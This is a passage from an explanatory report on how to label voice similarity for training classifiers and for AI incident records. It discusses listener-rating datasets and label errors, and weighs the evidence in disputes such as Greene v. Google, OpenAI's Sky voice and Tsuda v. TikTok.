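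Results from mid-2026 are not much more encouraging. *SpeakerCard-1M* (2026) tested eight models on pitch, one of the more obvious differences between voices, by asking them to choose between two descriptions. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was right 77% of the time, and the average was 66%. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) compared seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human ratings of synthetic speech. The models matched people's ratings especially poorly on whether a voice still sounded like the same speaker after a change such as a furious delivery. Ayllon and colleagues work for Hume AI, which sells voice technology, and they still use human ratings as their main measure. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to test them against listeners on the same kind of voices before relying on them.

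## Training identity and similarity classifiers on listeners' labels

Speaker-recognition scores measure voice similarity imperfectly, partly because developers train the models on speaker labels. They can train a model on listeners' answers instead, but the right choice depends on what the classifier is for.

### Which labels suit which classifier

A classifier that identifies speakers needs labels taken from records of who spoke. If a developer trains it on listeners' answers instead, it also learns the listeners' mistakes. A classifier that predicts how similar two voices will sound to listeners needs listeners' ratings as labels, because those ratings are the ground truth for that task.

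Some developers want a classifier that detects when a speech model departs from an approved voice, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. *Automatic Evaluation of Speaker Similarity* (Deja, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) describes a related fault, "speaker leakage", in which a synthesis system trained on many speakers may produce a voice that is over-represented in similar training recordings instead of the requested one. The labels for this task should come from provenance, such as records of which voice the developer requested and whose recordings went into it. But a clip made with the right settings can still drift, and the approved actor's own voice varies too, so the developer has to state how much variation is acceptable, for instance by allowing whispering but not a change of accent.

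The table shows how labels for the same clip could differ. The ratings are invented and compare each clip with the approved actor's normal speech on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Clip | Who spoke? | What do listeners hear? | Has the voice departed from the approved one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor whispering | The actor | 2 | No, if the tolerance covers whispering |
| A skilled impersonator | Somebody else | 5 | Yes, however good the imitation |
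| Synthetic speech that has lost the actor's accent | Nobody | 4 | Depends on the tolerance for accent |

### How VoxSim's labels came about

Ahn and colleagues built VoxSim to train models that predict perceived similarity. They report that 12 listeners gave 69,409 ratings of 41,578 pairs of VoxCeleb clips, but Chen and colleagues count 13 listeners and 27,697 unique pairs in the same data. Several choices about how to collect the ratings affect what the labels mean.

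The scale runs from 1 ("Definitely different speakers") to 6 ("Definitely the same speaker"), so it measures confidence about identity, as the Voice Conversion Challenge's scale does. Similarity between two different speakers therefore affects the ratings mainly when it makes listeners unsure whether they are hearing the same person. The Japanese and English ratings that Kishi and colleagues used avoid this problem because they cover only pairs of different people and run from −3 (very dissimilar) to +3 (very similar).

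Other researchers also mix the two questions. *VoiceStar* (2025), which introduces a speech synthesis system, asked listeners to choose the clip that sounded more similar to a reference, but defined similarity as "Essentially whether two recordings are from the same speaker". It also asked them to consider recording conditions, whereas VoxSim's listeners had to ignore the acoustic environment. Ratings from the two tests are not interchangeable, although both are called "speaker similarity".

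Ahn and colleagues also asked listeners to use the six ratings as evenly as possible, so that scores wouldn't cluster at 1 and 6. This probably helped with ranking, since it pushed listeners to distinguish between pairs they might otherwise all have rated 1. But it also means that a rating of 4 ("Possibly the same speaker") doesn't reliably show that the listener believed the speakers were the same. About 60 of every 100 pairs have different speakers. A listener who identified every speaker correctly and used the ratings equally often would give 50 pairs a 4 or higher, although only 40 have a single speaker, so at least ten pairs of different speakers would be rated 4 or higher.

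During collection, the researchers compared each listener's ratings with the true speaker labels. If a listener's equal error rate (EER) was far from the group's average, the researchers gave feedback and asked for a reassessment. This is a sensible check for carelessness, but it also biases the labels towards true speaker identity. A careful listener who hears one changeable speaker as two people has a high error rate, and may respond to feedback by trying harder to work out who is speaking. The listeners' final average EER of 17.7% therefore does not measure how well people do without feedback.

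Finally, the researchers removed pairs whose highest and lowest ratings differed by more than 3 points, such as a pair rated 1 and 5. This rule removes some rating mistakes, but also pairs that people really hear differently. Suppose half of all listeners would rate a pair 1 and the other half would rate it 6. If two listeners rate it, there is a 50% chance that they disagree and the pair is removed. Otherwise it stays in the data as a unanimous 1 or a unanimous 6. The remaining ratings therefore make listeners look more certain than they are, especially about the borderline voices that matter most in disputes.

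### What training on the ratings achieves

Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned two speaker-recognition models on the ratings, ECAPA-TDNN and a version that takes its input from WavLM. They tested the models on 109 speakers who were not in the training set and on ratings of converted speech from the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge (VCC2018). The table gives the correlation between each model's scores and the average ratings.

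| Training | VoxSim, ECAPA-TDNN | VoxSim, WavLM version | VCC2018, ECAPA-TDNN | VCC2018, WavLM version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker recognition only | 0.768 | 0.752 | 0.512 | 0.439 |
| Then VoxSim ratings | 0.829 | 0.835 | 0.562 | 0.566 |
| Then VCC2018 ratings | – | – | 0.576 | 0.594 |
| Then VoxSim and VCC2018 ratings | – | – | 0.605 | 0.609 |

Fine-tuning helped, and speaker labels remained useful as a starting point. ECAPA-TDNN trained on the ratings alone reached a correlation of only 0.761. Individual predictions were still rough. The most accurate model came within half a point of the average rating on 42% of pairs, compared with 32% before fine-tuning.

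It's less clear how much the models learned about degrees of similarity. The VoxSim test includes same-speaker pairs, which Chen and colleagues showed can inflate the correlation, and Ahn and colleagues don't report results for different-speaker pairs separately. The training and test ratings also came from the same pool of listeners, so a model could score higher by learning how those listeners tend to rate.

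The transfer to VCC2018 is better evidence, because both the listeners and the kind of speech differed. Models trained on VoxSim's natural recordings did almost as well on converted speech as models trained on converted speech. However, the VCC2018 listeners also rated whether two clips had the same speaker, so the transfer doesn't show that either set of ratings measures similarity. The conversion systems date from 2018, so current clones might give different results.

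The correlation of 0.835 also implies that VoxSim's ratings are fairly reliable. By the earlier formulas, assuming two ratings per pair, a model could hardly reach that correlation unless a single rating had a reliability of at least about 0.54. Jaggy and colleagues' listeners, who compared the voices of male strangers, had a reliability of only 0.31. VoxSim's higher figure would be expected, because its test includes same-speaker pairs and leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement.

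### SVSNet and the 354-system dataset

VoxSim has many speakers but few ratings per pair, while Deja and colleagues had at least 20 listeners for every example but only 13 target speakers.

| Dataset | Speakers | Pairs | Ratings | Ratings per pair | Speech compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCC2018 | 12 | 21,562 | 30,864 | 1.4 | Converted and natural |
| Deja and colleagues | 13 | 18,493 | 730,308 | 39.5 | Outputs of 354 synthesis systems and reference clips |
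| VoxSim | 1,251 | 41,578 | 69,409 | 1.7 | Natural |

In *SVSNet*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network from scratch on the VCC2018 ratings. Its predictions correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.574 for single pairs of clips and at 0.965 for the average scores of the 38 systems in the challenge, including two reference systems. The test used 6,000 ratings, or roughly 160 per system, so averaging cancelled out much of the random error in individual ratings. A model like this can therefore be good at choosing between two conversion systems but unreliable about a particular clip.

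SVSNet did less well on systems from the 2020 challenge, most of which used newer methods to generate sound. Its correlation with the systems' average scores fell to 0.819, slightly below the 0.844 for ordinary x-vector scores, which used no similarity ratings. Combining the two methods raised the correlation to as much as 0.885. In *SVSNet+*, Yin, Chi and colleagues (2024) replaced the part of the network that processes sound with large pre-trained speech models. This generally improved results for both years, but their 2018 figures are somewhat inflated because they used the 2018 test set to choose which version of each model to keep.

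Anyone who reuses the 2018 ratings should also check the direction of the scale. Hu and colleagues describe 1 as "same speaker" and 4 as "different speakers", while Yin and colleagues say that higher scores mean the speakers are more similar.

Deja and colleagues used ratings from 0 to 100 by native speakers trained in the task. The cosine distance between speaker embeddings correlated at −0.63 with the average ratings, and their best model, which predicted ratings from the embeddings, reached a correlation of 0.78. They compare this with an upper bound of 0.84, the correlation between the average ratings of two random halves of the listeners. But that correlation measures the reliability of only half the panel. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the full panel's average has a reliability of about 0.91, which puts the noise ceiling at about 0.96, so the model has more room to improve than the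 paper suggests.

The paper's 96% accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because a prediction counted as correct if it fell within one standard deviation of the average rating, and listeners' ratings varied considerably. With so few target speakers, the results are weak evidence of how well the model would do with new voices.

To catch leakage that affects only part of a sentence, the researchers also trained a model on one-second pieces, and this model had a correlation of 0.76. They gave every piece the rating of the whole clip, so if the voice changed for only one second, that second would get the same label as the rest. A developer who wants to detect brief departures from an approved voice needs labels that include the time of each change.

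### How label errors distort accuracy

Suppose listeners label 1,000 pairs as "same" or "different", with a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. These rates are invented, but they are close to those of listeners who didn't know *Breaking Bad* and heard calm clips from it.

| True speakers | Listeners label "same" | Listeners label "different" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 same-speaker pairs | 300 | 200 |
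| 500 different-speaker pairs | 100 | 400 |

A classifier that identified every speaker correctly would match 700 labels (300 + 400), so it would appear to be 70% accurate. A classifier that copied all the listeners' mistakes would appear to be 100% accurate.

The types of error would also be misleading. The perfect classifier answers "different" for 100 of the 400 pairs labelled "same", an apparent miss rate of 25%, and "same" for 200 of the 600 pairs labelled "different", an apparent false-alarm rate of 33%. It therefore seems more prone to false alarms than to misses, whereas the listeners miss more often than they give false alarms. A developer who responded by making the classifier stricter about answering "same" would make it worse.

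The distortion also depends on the proportion of same-speaker pairs. If only 100 of the 1,000 pairs had a single speaker, listeners would label 60 of those "same", along with 180 of the 900 different-speaker pairs. The perfect classifier would reject those 180, so it would appear to miss 75% of the 240 pairs labeled "same".

More data can help if the errors are random. If every same-speaker pair has a 40% chance of getting the wrong label, whatever it sounds like, "same" is still the more common label for such pairs. A classifier trained on enough of them can learn the right answer, although its measured accuracy will be too low if it is tested against labels with the same kind of errors.

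Now suppose one clip is whispered in 200 of the 500 same-speaker pairs. Listeners answer "different" for 90% of these pairs and about 7% of the other 300. The overall miss rate is still 40%, but whispered pairs are now usually labeled "different", so the classifier learns to treat a whisper as a sign of another speaker. Training on a million more pairs labeled this way would only reinforce the error. Asking more listeners about each whispered pair wouldn't help either, because most of them make the same mistake.

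According to *Speech After Gender*, such errors likely arise because non-expert listeners tend to assume that the texture of a person's voice is fixed. The speaker-recognition models in the study had a similar weakness, and training them on the listeners' answers would probably reinforce it. But if the goal is to predict listeners' answers, "different" is the correct label for most of the whispered pairs.

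### Modelling each listener's errors

Researchers can try to estimate how reliable each listener is and weight the answers accordingly. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who worked on patient records in which nobody knew the true answers. For same-different judgements, it can work like this:

1. Take the majority answer for each pair as a first guess at the truth.
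2. Use those guesses to estimate each listener's miss and false-alarm rates.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each pair has one speaker.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Weighting listeners' answers by their accuracy can produce a different label from a majority vote. Suppose Ana answers "same" for 90% of same-speaker pairs and 10% of different-speaker pairs, while Ben and Caro each answer "same" for 60% of same-speaker pairs and 20% of different-speaker pairs. For one pair, Ana answers "same" and the other two answer "different". Ana's answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 in favour of one speaker, and each of the others has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The product of the three ratios is 2.25. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the probability that this pair comes from one speaker is 69%.

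Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the listeners' errors are independent given the true answer. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists both this assumption and the assumption that each person behaves consistently. Whispered pairs violate independence because most listeners make the same mistake on them. The method would treat their agreement as evidence that they were right, and could lower the estimated accuracy of a listener who correctly answered "same".

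It can also overfit, which means fitting chance patterns in a small set of answers. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes simpler versions to reduce overfitting.

VoxSim's released ratings include a listener number and the true speaker label, so users can measure each listener's identity errors directly, without estimating the true answer. The method is harder to justify for similarity because it assumes that each pair has one true answer. If some listeners judge by pitch and others by accent, it counts one group's answers as errors.

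### Keeping the spread of ratings

A developer can also keep every rating instead of only the average. Deja and colleagues tried two ways of using the extra information. One was to divide the model's error on each example by the standard deviation of its ratings:

loss = |average rating − predicted rating| ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

An error of 10 points adds 1 to the loss if the standard deviation of listeners' ratings is 10, but only 0.4 if it is 25, so training gives more weight to examples where listeners agree. This weighting raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.71. Training on individual ratings as well raised it to 0.78. However, when the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each of their ten test sets, the average rose from 0.69 to 0.71, and the results varied widely between sets.

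Ahn and colleagues found no clear difference between training on individual and average ratings, perhaps because two ratings per pair give little information about how listeners in general would disagree. A full set of ratings lets a model predict both the average rating and how much listeners disagree, but it can't correct a bias that most listeners share.

### Adding pairs with known speakers

Organisers can mix in pairs whose speakers they know and use them to estimate listeners' error rates. In the example with 1,000 pairs, listeners labelled 40% of them "same". If the organisers know that the hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate 20%, they can work out the true share of same-speaker pairs:

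(0.40 − 0.20) ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 50%

This corrects the total but doesn't show which labels are wrong. It is also sensitive to errors in the rates. With 100 known same-speaker pairs, a measured hit rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points. A true hit rate of 70% would change the corrected total to 40%, and a true rate of 50% would change it to 67%.

Known pairs can also give the Dawid-Skene method better starting estimates than majority votes. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) similarly used 400 human-checked labels to set the initial error rates of two language models that classified code comments.

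The pairs with known answers have to resemble the pairs in question. In *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), a pilot study, listeners judged speakers correctly in 91.7% of pairs of natural recordings but only 85.1% of pairs that combined natural and synthetic speech. The error rate on natural recordings would have understated the error rate on the mixed pairs by almost half. Perceived similarity has no known answers, and scoring listeners on speaker identity could push their similarity ratings towards judgments of identity, as VoxSim's feedback may have done.

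### Errors in recorded identity

Recorded identity is the right label for a classifier that identifies speakers, but the records can also be wrong. VoxCeleb's creators collected clips from YouTube automatically, using video titles and face recognition. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* examined 232 pairs that all the top systems of 2022 and 2023 got wrong. Of the 16 pairs labeled "same speaker", 12 were mislabeled. Four of these involved different people with the same name, and eight involved siblings of a celebrity whose name was in the video's title. None of the 216 pairs labeled "different speakers" were mislabeled.

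Twelve wrong labels among 208,008 pairs have little effect on most results, but they can matter for the best systems, because one of the 2023 winners made only five errors on 16,576 pairs of longer clips. There may also be more than twelve wrong labels, since the organisers checked only pairs on which every winner disagreed with the label.

VoxCeleb2, the larger collection that developers use for training, had looser checks. *Who Do I Sound Like?* (2018) found that the Finnish president Tarja Halonen had been confused with the American talk-show host Conan O'Brien. Qin, Li and colleagues removed 28,343 suspicious clips out of 1,092,009, or 2.6% (*Simple Attention Module based Speaker Verification with Iterative noisy label detection*, 2021). Retraining without them reduced one model's EER from 0.73% to 0.67%.

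Account names are less dependable. In Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers record online, several people sometimes use one account. Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues (2026), in *TidyVoice*, checked 4,907 accounts with recordings in more than one language and concluded that 433 (about 9%) probably contained more than one speaker. Mistakes can also give one person several IDs. *A Framework for Unified Real-time Personalized and Non-Personalized Speech Enhancement* (2023) describes a dataset where this happened to some speakers, and where some recordings had several speakers.

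The last three of these clean-ups relied on speaker embeddings, removing or avoiding recordings whose similarity scores fell on the wrong side of a cutoff. This probably catches many real errors, but it can also remove correctly labelled recordings of people whose voices vary a lot. Farhadipour and colleagues had to compare voices across languages, where even recordings of the same person tend to score lower. A test set cleaned this way is also easier for similar models, because the recordings they would have got wrong are gone. Before discarding a suspicious recording, a developer should ideally check it against something other than its sound, such as the video it came from. Developers who hire their own voice actors can avoid most of these problems by noting who spoke in each session.

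## Labelling voice incidents and disputes

People who compile records of AI incidents also have to label voices, but they usually work from news reports and court filings, without access to recording sessions or training data. A headline like "AI copies radio host's voice" could mean that listeners heard a resemblance, that somebody imitated him, or that a company used his recordings. An incident record needs a separate label for each.

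### Four labels and their evidence

| Label | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance noticed | Some listeners thought the voice sounded like a particular person | Their own reports, ideally made before anyone suggested a name |
| Listeners deceived | Some listeners formed a false belief about the voice | Evidence of what they believed, and a record showing it was false |
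| Deliberate imitation | Somebody set out to make the voice sound like that person | Casting notes, instructions to an actor, messages, or a name or picture that points to the person |
| Recordings used | The person's recordings went into making the voice | Training-data lists, reference clips, session files or engineers' logs |

The labels can occur in almost any combination. According to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026), book narrators and others have sued over the alleged use of their voices to develop AI systems. That allegation could be true even if no product sounds like any of them.

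Each label also needs a status, such as established, alleged, disputed or unknown. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether an empty field means that nobody used the recordings or that nobody outside the company knows whether anyone did.

### The evidence in Greene v. Google

David Greene filed his suit in Santa Clara County, California, on 23 January 2026. In his *Complaint* (2026), he says that Google "took, copied, or otherwise imitated" recordings of his voice and made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used". He therefore alleges both copying and imitation, and an incident record containing only "Greene alleges that Google trained on his voice" omits the alleged imitation.

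Google calls the allegations "baseless", according to Newser's *Radio Host Alleges Google's AI Podcast Voice Mimics Him*. If the voice came from a hired actor, as Google says, the "recordings used" label applies to the actor. That label would not show whether Google chose or directed the actor to sound like Greene.

The listener evidence consists mostly of unprompted reports. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the former colleague who emailed Greene wrote "I'm probably the 148th person to ask this". The number was presumably a joke, so a labeller should not record it as 148 reports. Newser reports that friends, colleagues and listeners assumed Greene had licensed his voice. Neither side says he did, so that assumption was wrong regardless of which side is right about the training data. A labeller could therefore record that some listeners were reportedly deceived about licensing.

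Greene also quotes two reviews of NotebookLM. A writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, thought one voice "sounded eerily like" Greene. The other review, from a travel-technology site, compares the podcast to a "typical NPR explainer" and doesn't mention Greene in the passage he quotes. It is evidence that the podcast resembles a style of broadcasting rather than Greene himself.

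Greene's audio exhibits have a different weakness, which is that the clips being compared share a subject. His side uploaded excerpts from his political podcast to NotebookLM, had the hosts discuss them, and offered the results for comparison with the originals. The shared subject may make the two voices seem more alike than they are. A neutral script would make the comparison fairer.

### From recognition to training

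The argument that Google trained its model on Greene because people recognised him needs roughly these premises:

1. People thought of Greene when they heard the host, without any prompting.
2. The voice itself made them think of him.
3. The voice resembles Greene in particular, rather than public-radio presenters in general.
4. So close a resemblance would be very unlikely by chance.
5. Google achieved it by using Greene's recordings, rather than through an actor who sounds like him.

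There is good evidence for the first premise, at least for some listeners. But we don't know how many people heard the host and didn't think of Greene. Millions of people have used NotebookLM, and those who noticed no resemblance had no reason to email him about it. Dozens of reports could come from a large share of his regular listeners or from a very small one.

The second premise is plausible but less certain. NotebookLM produces a conversational explainer with two hosts, which is close to what Greene did for a living, so the format may have brought him to mind. Later reports are weaker evidence than early ones because press coverage had named him by then, and suggestion can affect whom people think they recognise.

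Evidence on the third premise is mixed. Several people independently picked out Greene, but others named Leo Laporte or *Armchair Expert*. The host could resemble all of them in some respects.

The fourth premise is easy to overrate because Greene became the subject of the dispute only after people had noticed a likeness. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an actor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sounding this much like any given broadcaster, and that there are 2,000 broadcasters whose friends would write to them about it. If the resemblances are independent, the chance that the actor sounds like at least one of them is:

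1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

It would not be surprising for the voice to resemble some well-known person, though a resemblance to Greene would be surprising if somebody had named him beforehand. Google may also have wanted an actor with a public-radio manner, which would make a resemblance to an NPR host even more likely.

Even if the resemblance isn't a coincidence, the fifth premise doesn't follow. A company can get a similar voice by casting a soundalike or by telling an actor to imitate someone. Greene infers that Google used his recordings from his fame, the similarity of the voice and Google's access to broadcast audio. That access made training on him possible, but Google also had access to recordings of thousands of other broadcasters. And a large speech model could have been trained on his programmes without any noticeable effect on this host, in which case the resemblance would not be evidence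 of that training.

The public evidence therefore supports "resemblance noticed" fairly well and "recordings used" only as a disputed allegation.

### The forensic firm's score

Greene also consulted a voice-recognition company, which he doesn't name in the complaint. It compared the host's voice with recordings from *Left, Right & Center* and *Morning Edition* and reported a "confidence rating" of 53–60% on a scale from −100% to 100%. The company considers anything above 50% "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. Its chief executive concluded that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice.

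The score isn't a probability, because a probability can't be negative, so it shouldn't be read as "slightly more likely than not". The company compared other NPR hosts with the synthetic voice by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, so the rating may be a cosine similarity multiplied by 100. If so, the threshold for a high score would depend on the model and the recordings.

The score is not a likelihood ratio either. To calculate one, the company would need to know how often its software gives such scores when a developer has used the person's recordings and when a developer has not. It would also need to choose which alternative hypothesis to test. The figures below are invented.

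| How a developer made the synthetic voice | Share of voices scoring 53–60% |
|---|---|
| From the person's own recordings | 20% |
| From an unrelated man's recordings | 0.1% |
| From the recordings of a man whom listeners mistake for the person | 10% |

The likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 if the alternative source is an unrelated man, but only 20 ÷ 10 = 2 if it is a soundalike. The soundalike comparison is much closer to the dispute, since Google says the voice came from an actor and people had already noticed the likeness. If voices made from a person's own recordings nearly always scored above 80%, a score of 53–60% would even count against Greene, because it would suggest a different source.

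The company tried to rule out a general NPR voice as the explanation, and found little or no similarity between the host and other NPR presenters. This makes a resemblance specific to Greene more plausible, but common speaker embeddings largely miss rhythm, which is probably a large part of what people mean by an NPR delivery. Comparing the host with the actor Google says it hired would be more useful. If that actor's session recordings scored 90% against the host, a 60% score for Greene would be much less impressive.

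The complaint gives no error rates for the 50% cutoff. Software for comparing speakers can at most support the claim that two samples came from one person, which is not what Greene alleges. Inferring the contents of a training set from a similar embedding takes further evidence, and the chief executive's experience with such models is hard to evaluate without test results.

### What the courts have decided

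Google moved the suit to federal court in March 2026, arguing that it was about copied recordings and so belonged under federal copyright law. The US District Court for the Northern District of California sent it back to state court on 23 July in its *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). Judge Charles Breyer held that Greene was suing over the product's output, a voice that sounds like his own, rather than over the recordings that may have been used to make it.

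The order settled only which court should hear the case. In *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court* (2026), the lawyer Steve Vondran lists questions that remained open, including whether Google copied any recordings, whether the host imitates Greene and whether listeners would reasonably identify it as him.

Coats reports that the state court overruled Google's demurrer in October. In a demurrer, the defendant argues that a lawsuit should fail even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The case can continue because the court found that Greene's allegations, if proved, could support a legal claim. The judge did not have to decide whether the allegations are true, so the ruling shouldn't change the status of any of the four labels.

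The next stage could produce much better evidence. Vondran expects the parties to seek the actor's instructions, the training data, internal messages and any tests in which Google asked people who the voice sounded like.

### Midler v. Ford

Greene may not need to prove that Google copied his recordings, because of a 1980s case about a Ford commercial. Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing one of her songs in the commercial. She declined, so the agency licensed the song, hired one of her former backing singers, Ula Hedwig, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible.

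A federal appeals court ruled in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) that imitating a recording does not infringe its copyright, but that a voice is part of a person's identity. Under California common law, a company can be liable if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Midler could therefore sue even though the advertisement contained no recording of her.

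Listeners' reports were useful evidence in that case. People told Midler that the advertisement sounded exactly like her, and Hedwig's friends told Hedwig they had thought it was Midler. But the evidence that the imitation was deliberate came from the instructions to Hedwig. An incident record could mark resemblance, deception and deliberate imitation as established, while naming Hedwig as the singer.

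Google argued that Midler's case was different because a human did the imitating. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this distinction and described Greene's claims as just like Midler's, except that AI did the imitating. The ruling concerned copyright and jurisdiction, and Greene still has to prove his case.

Provenance may matter more for one of Greene's claims than for the other. He is suing under common law and under a California statute on the use of a person's voice. Midler's claim under the same statute failed because the voice in the advertisement was Hedwig's. If the state court reads the statute the same way, Greene may have to show that Google used his actual voice to win on that claim, whereas deliberate imitation could be enough for the common-law one. If Google hired a similar-sounding actor without having Greene in mind, Greene would have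 difficulty with both.

### OpenAI's Sky voice

In May 2024, the actress Scarlett Johansson said that Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, sounded "eerily similar" to hers, and that her closest friends could not tell the difference. OpenAI stopped using the voice. It said that Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress, whom it did not name, and that it had never intended the voice to resemble Johansson's.

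The evidence of intent is stronger than in Greene's case, but it is mixed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Johansson to voice ChatGPT in September 2023, and she declined. He approached her again shortly before OpenAI demonstrated a new version in May 2024. On the day of the demonstration he posted the word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI assistant. Coincidence is a less convincing explanation here because OpenAI had sought her voice before the public noticed any likeness.

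However, The Washington Post reviewed documents and recordings indicating that OpenAI had hired the other actress months before Altman first contacted Johansson. The actress's agent said nobody had mentioned Johansson or the film to her client, and the actress's natural voice sounded identical to Sky in the test recordings the newspaper heard. OpenAI therefore can't have hired her as a replacement after Johansson refused. It could still have had Johansson in mind earlier, or have liked the actress's voice because it resembled Johansson's.

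Short accounts can obscure the order of events. The Straits Times' *Japanese anime actor fights TikTok over AI voice cloning* (2026) says that OpenAI had to apologise over a voice "released after she [Johansson] declined to work with OpenAI". A reader could take this to mean that OpenAI *made* the voice after she declined. Altman's apology was also for not communicating better with Johansson, and he denied any imitation in the same statement.

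NPR commissioned an acoustic comparison from a speech laboratory at Arizona State University. The researchers used several AI models to compare Sky's voice with those of Johansson and about 600 other professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky's than 98% of the others were, but the models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as more similar. Sky's voice was slightly higher in pitch and more expressive, while Johansson's was breathier. Visar Berisha, who led the researchers, concluded that the voices were similar but probably not identical.

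This result is more informative than the score in Greene's complaint because it comes with a comparison group. The 98% means that about 12 of the 600 actresses (2%) were at least as close to Sky as Johansson was. It is not the probability that Sky came from Johansson, and a similarity this close does not show that OpenAI used an actress's recordings. The comparison supports "resemblance noticed". The case for "deliberate imitation" depends on Altman's approaches and his post, and the hiring records are evidence against it. There is no good public evidence for "recordings used".

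### Tsuda v. TikTok

Kenjiro Tsuda, the Japanese voice actor who plays Kento Nanami in the anime *Jujutsu Kaisen*, is known for his deep baritone. In November 2025 he sued TikTok, demanding that it remove videos about urban legends and the paranormal whose narrator sounded like him. Jiji Press' *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use* reports at least 188 such videos. An anonymous account with over 200,000 followers had posted them.

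TikTok argued that the narration used a "generic male voice" and that any similarity to Tsuda was subjective. *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* (Amber V, 2026) reports that the uploader had claimed on another website to have trained the AI on a friend's voice. If true, that would answer the question about recordings, but the claim is unverified, and the uploader is anonymous and had an obvious reason to make it. Tsuda's lawyers cited an audio analysis showing a close resemblance, according to Particle.news' *Kenjiro Tsuda Sues TikTok Japan Over Alleged AI Voice Cloning*. As in Greene's case, a close resemblance doesn't establish whether the AI cloned Tsuda or the uploader's friend, who might sound like him.

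The account's name and picture are some of the best evidence of intent. It was called "Nanami", and its picture resembled the character Tsuda plays. Someone who had used a friend's voice without thinking of Tsuda would have had little reason to choose either. But the name and picture also weaken the listener evidence. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, says that viewers often commented on the similarity to Tsuda, but the account had already given them a strong hint to think of Tsuda.

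The Tokyo District Court dismissed Tsuda's claim on 30 September 2026 because the account and its videos were already gone. But it stated, for the first time in Japan, that publicity rights, which cover the commercial value of a celebrity's identity, can protect a voice. Presiding Judge Aya Takahashi called the voice "symbolic of individual personality" and considered that using it without permission, with an obvious intention to exploit Tsuda's commercial appeal, was an infringement.

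Headlines correctly reported both that Tsuda had lost and that the court had protected human voices, so a record with a single outcome field would omit one of these results. The court's remarks support the "deliberate imitation" label, although the anonymous uploader was not the defendant. The reported reasoning is about the appeal of Tsuda's voice, so it does not establish whose recordings trained the software.

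### A fabricated recording of a school principal

In the disputes above, most listeners noticed a likeness without being fooled about who was speaking. But in January 2024, a recording circulated in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks about pupils and staff. Many people in the school community believed it was him, including some who knew him. The school district put him on leave, and he received threats.

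Eiswert denied making the remarks, and his union suggested that somebody had used AI. In April, police arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, whom Eiswert had been investigating over a payment. Police had linked him to the email account that first distributed the recording. One forensic analyst found signs of AI-generated speech with background noise added afterwards, and another concluded that somebody had spliced several recordings together. In 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to a charge of disrupting school activities, meaning that he did not admit guilt but accepted that the prosecution had enough evidence to convict him.

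The people who recognised Eiswert's voice were probably right that it sounded like him, but they were wrong to infer that he had said the words. They also received the recording with his name attached, so they never had to identify the speaker unaided. An incident record written in the first week could properly have included "listeners identify the voice as the principal's" alongside his denial. The label "listeners deceived" became appropriate only once there was evidence that the recording was fabricated.

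### How incident databases record such cases

Two public databases collect reports of AI incidents, and they define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, includes *alleged* harms in which an AI system is implicated. Its entries name an "alleged" developer, an "alleged" deployer and the people allegedly harmed, and link to news reports. The entry on Sky presents the imitation as Johansson's allegation. This is a reasonable way to record a dispute, since the entry is accurate as long as she made the claim.

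But a single "alleged" label can cover claims with different levels of evidence. In Greene's case, it would apply both to the resemblance, which several people independently reported, and to the use of his recordings, for which there is no public record. A researcher who later counts "voice cloning incidents" in such a database could easily count soundalikes, clones and unresolved lawsuits together.

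The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find news articles, group them into events and classify them. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system has led to harm, including violations of human rights and intellectual property laws. An event that could plausibly lead to harm is a "hazard".

This distinction fits voice disputes badly. Calling Greene's suit an incident implies that harm has occurred, which the court has yet to decide, while calling it a hazard implies that the harm is still to come, which neither side believes. For now, "disputed incident" would be more accurate than either.

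Automatic collection also makes repeated reports look like independent confirmation. If 60 outlets report that Greene accuses Google of using his voice, they may all be relying on the same complaint. The number of articles reflects how much attention the case received and shouldn't raise anyone's confidence that the accusation is true.

### A worked record

The record below shows how an editor could describe Greene's case as of early December 2026.

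| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Male host of Google's NotebookLM podcasts, introduced in September 2024 |
| Allegation | Greene alleges that Google copied or otherwise imitated his voice without permission. Google denies it. |
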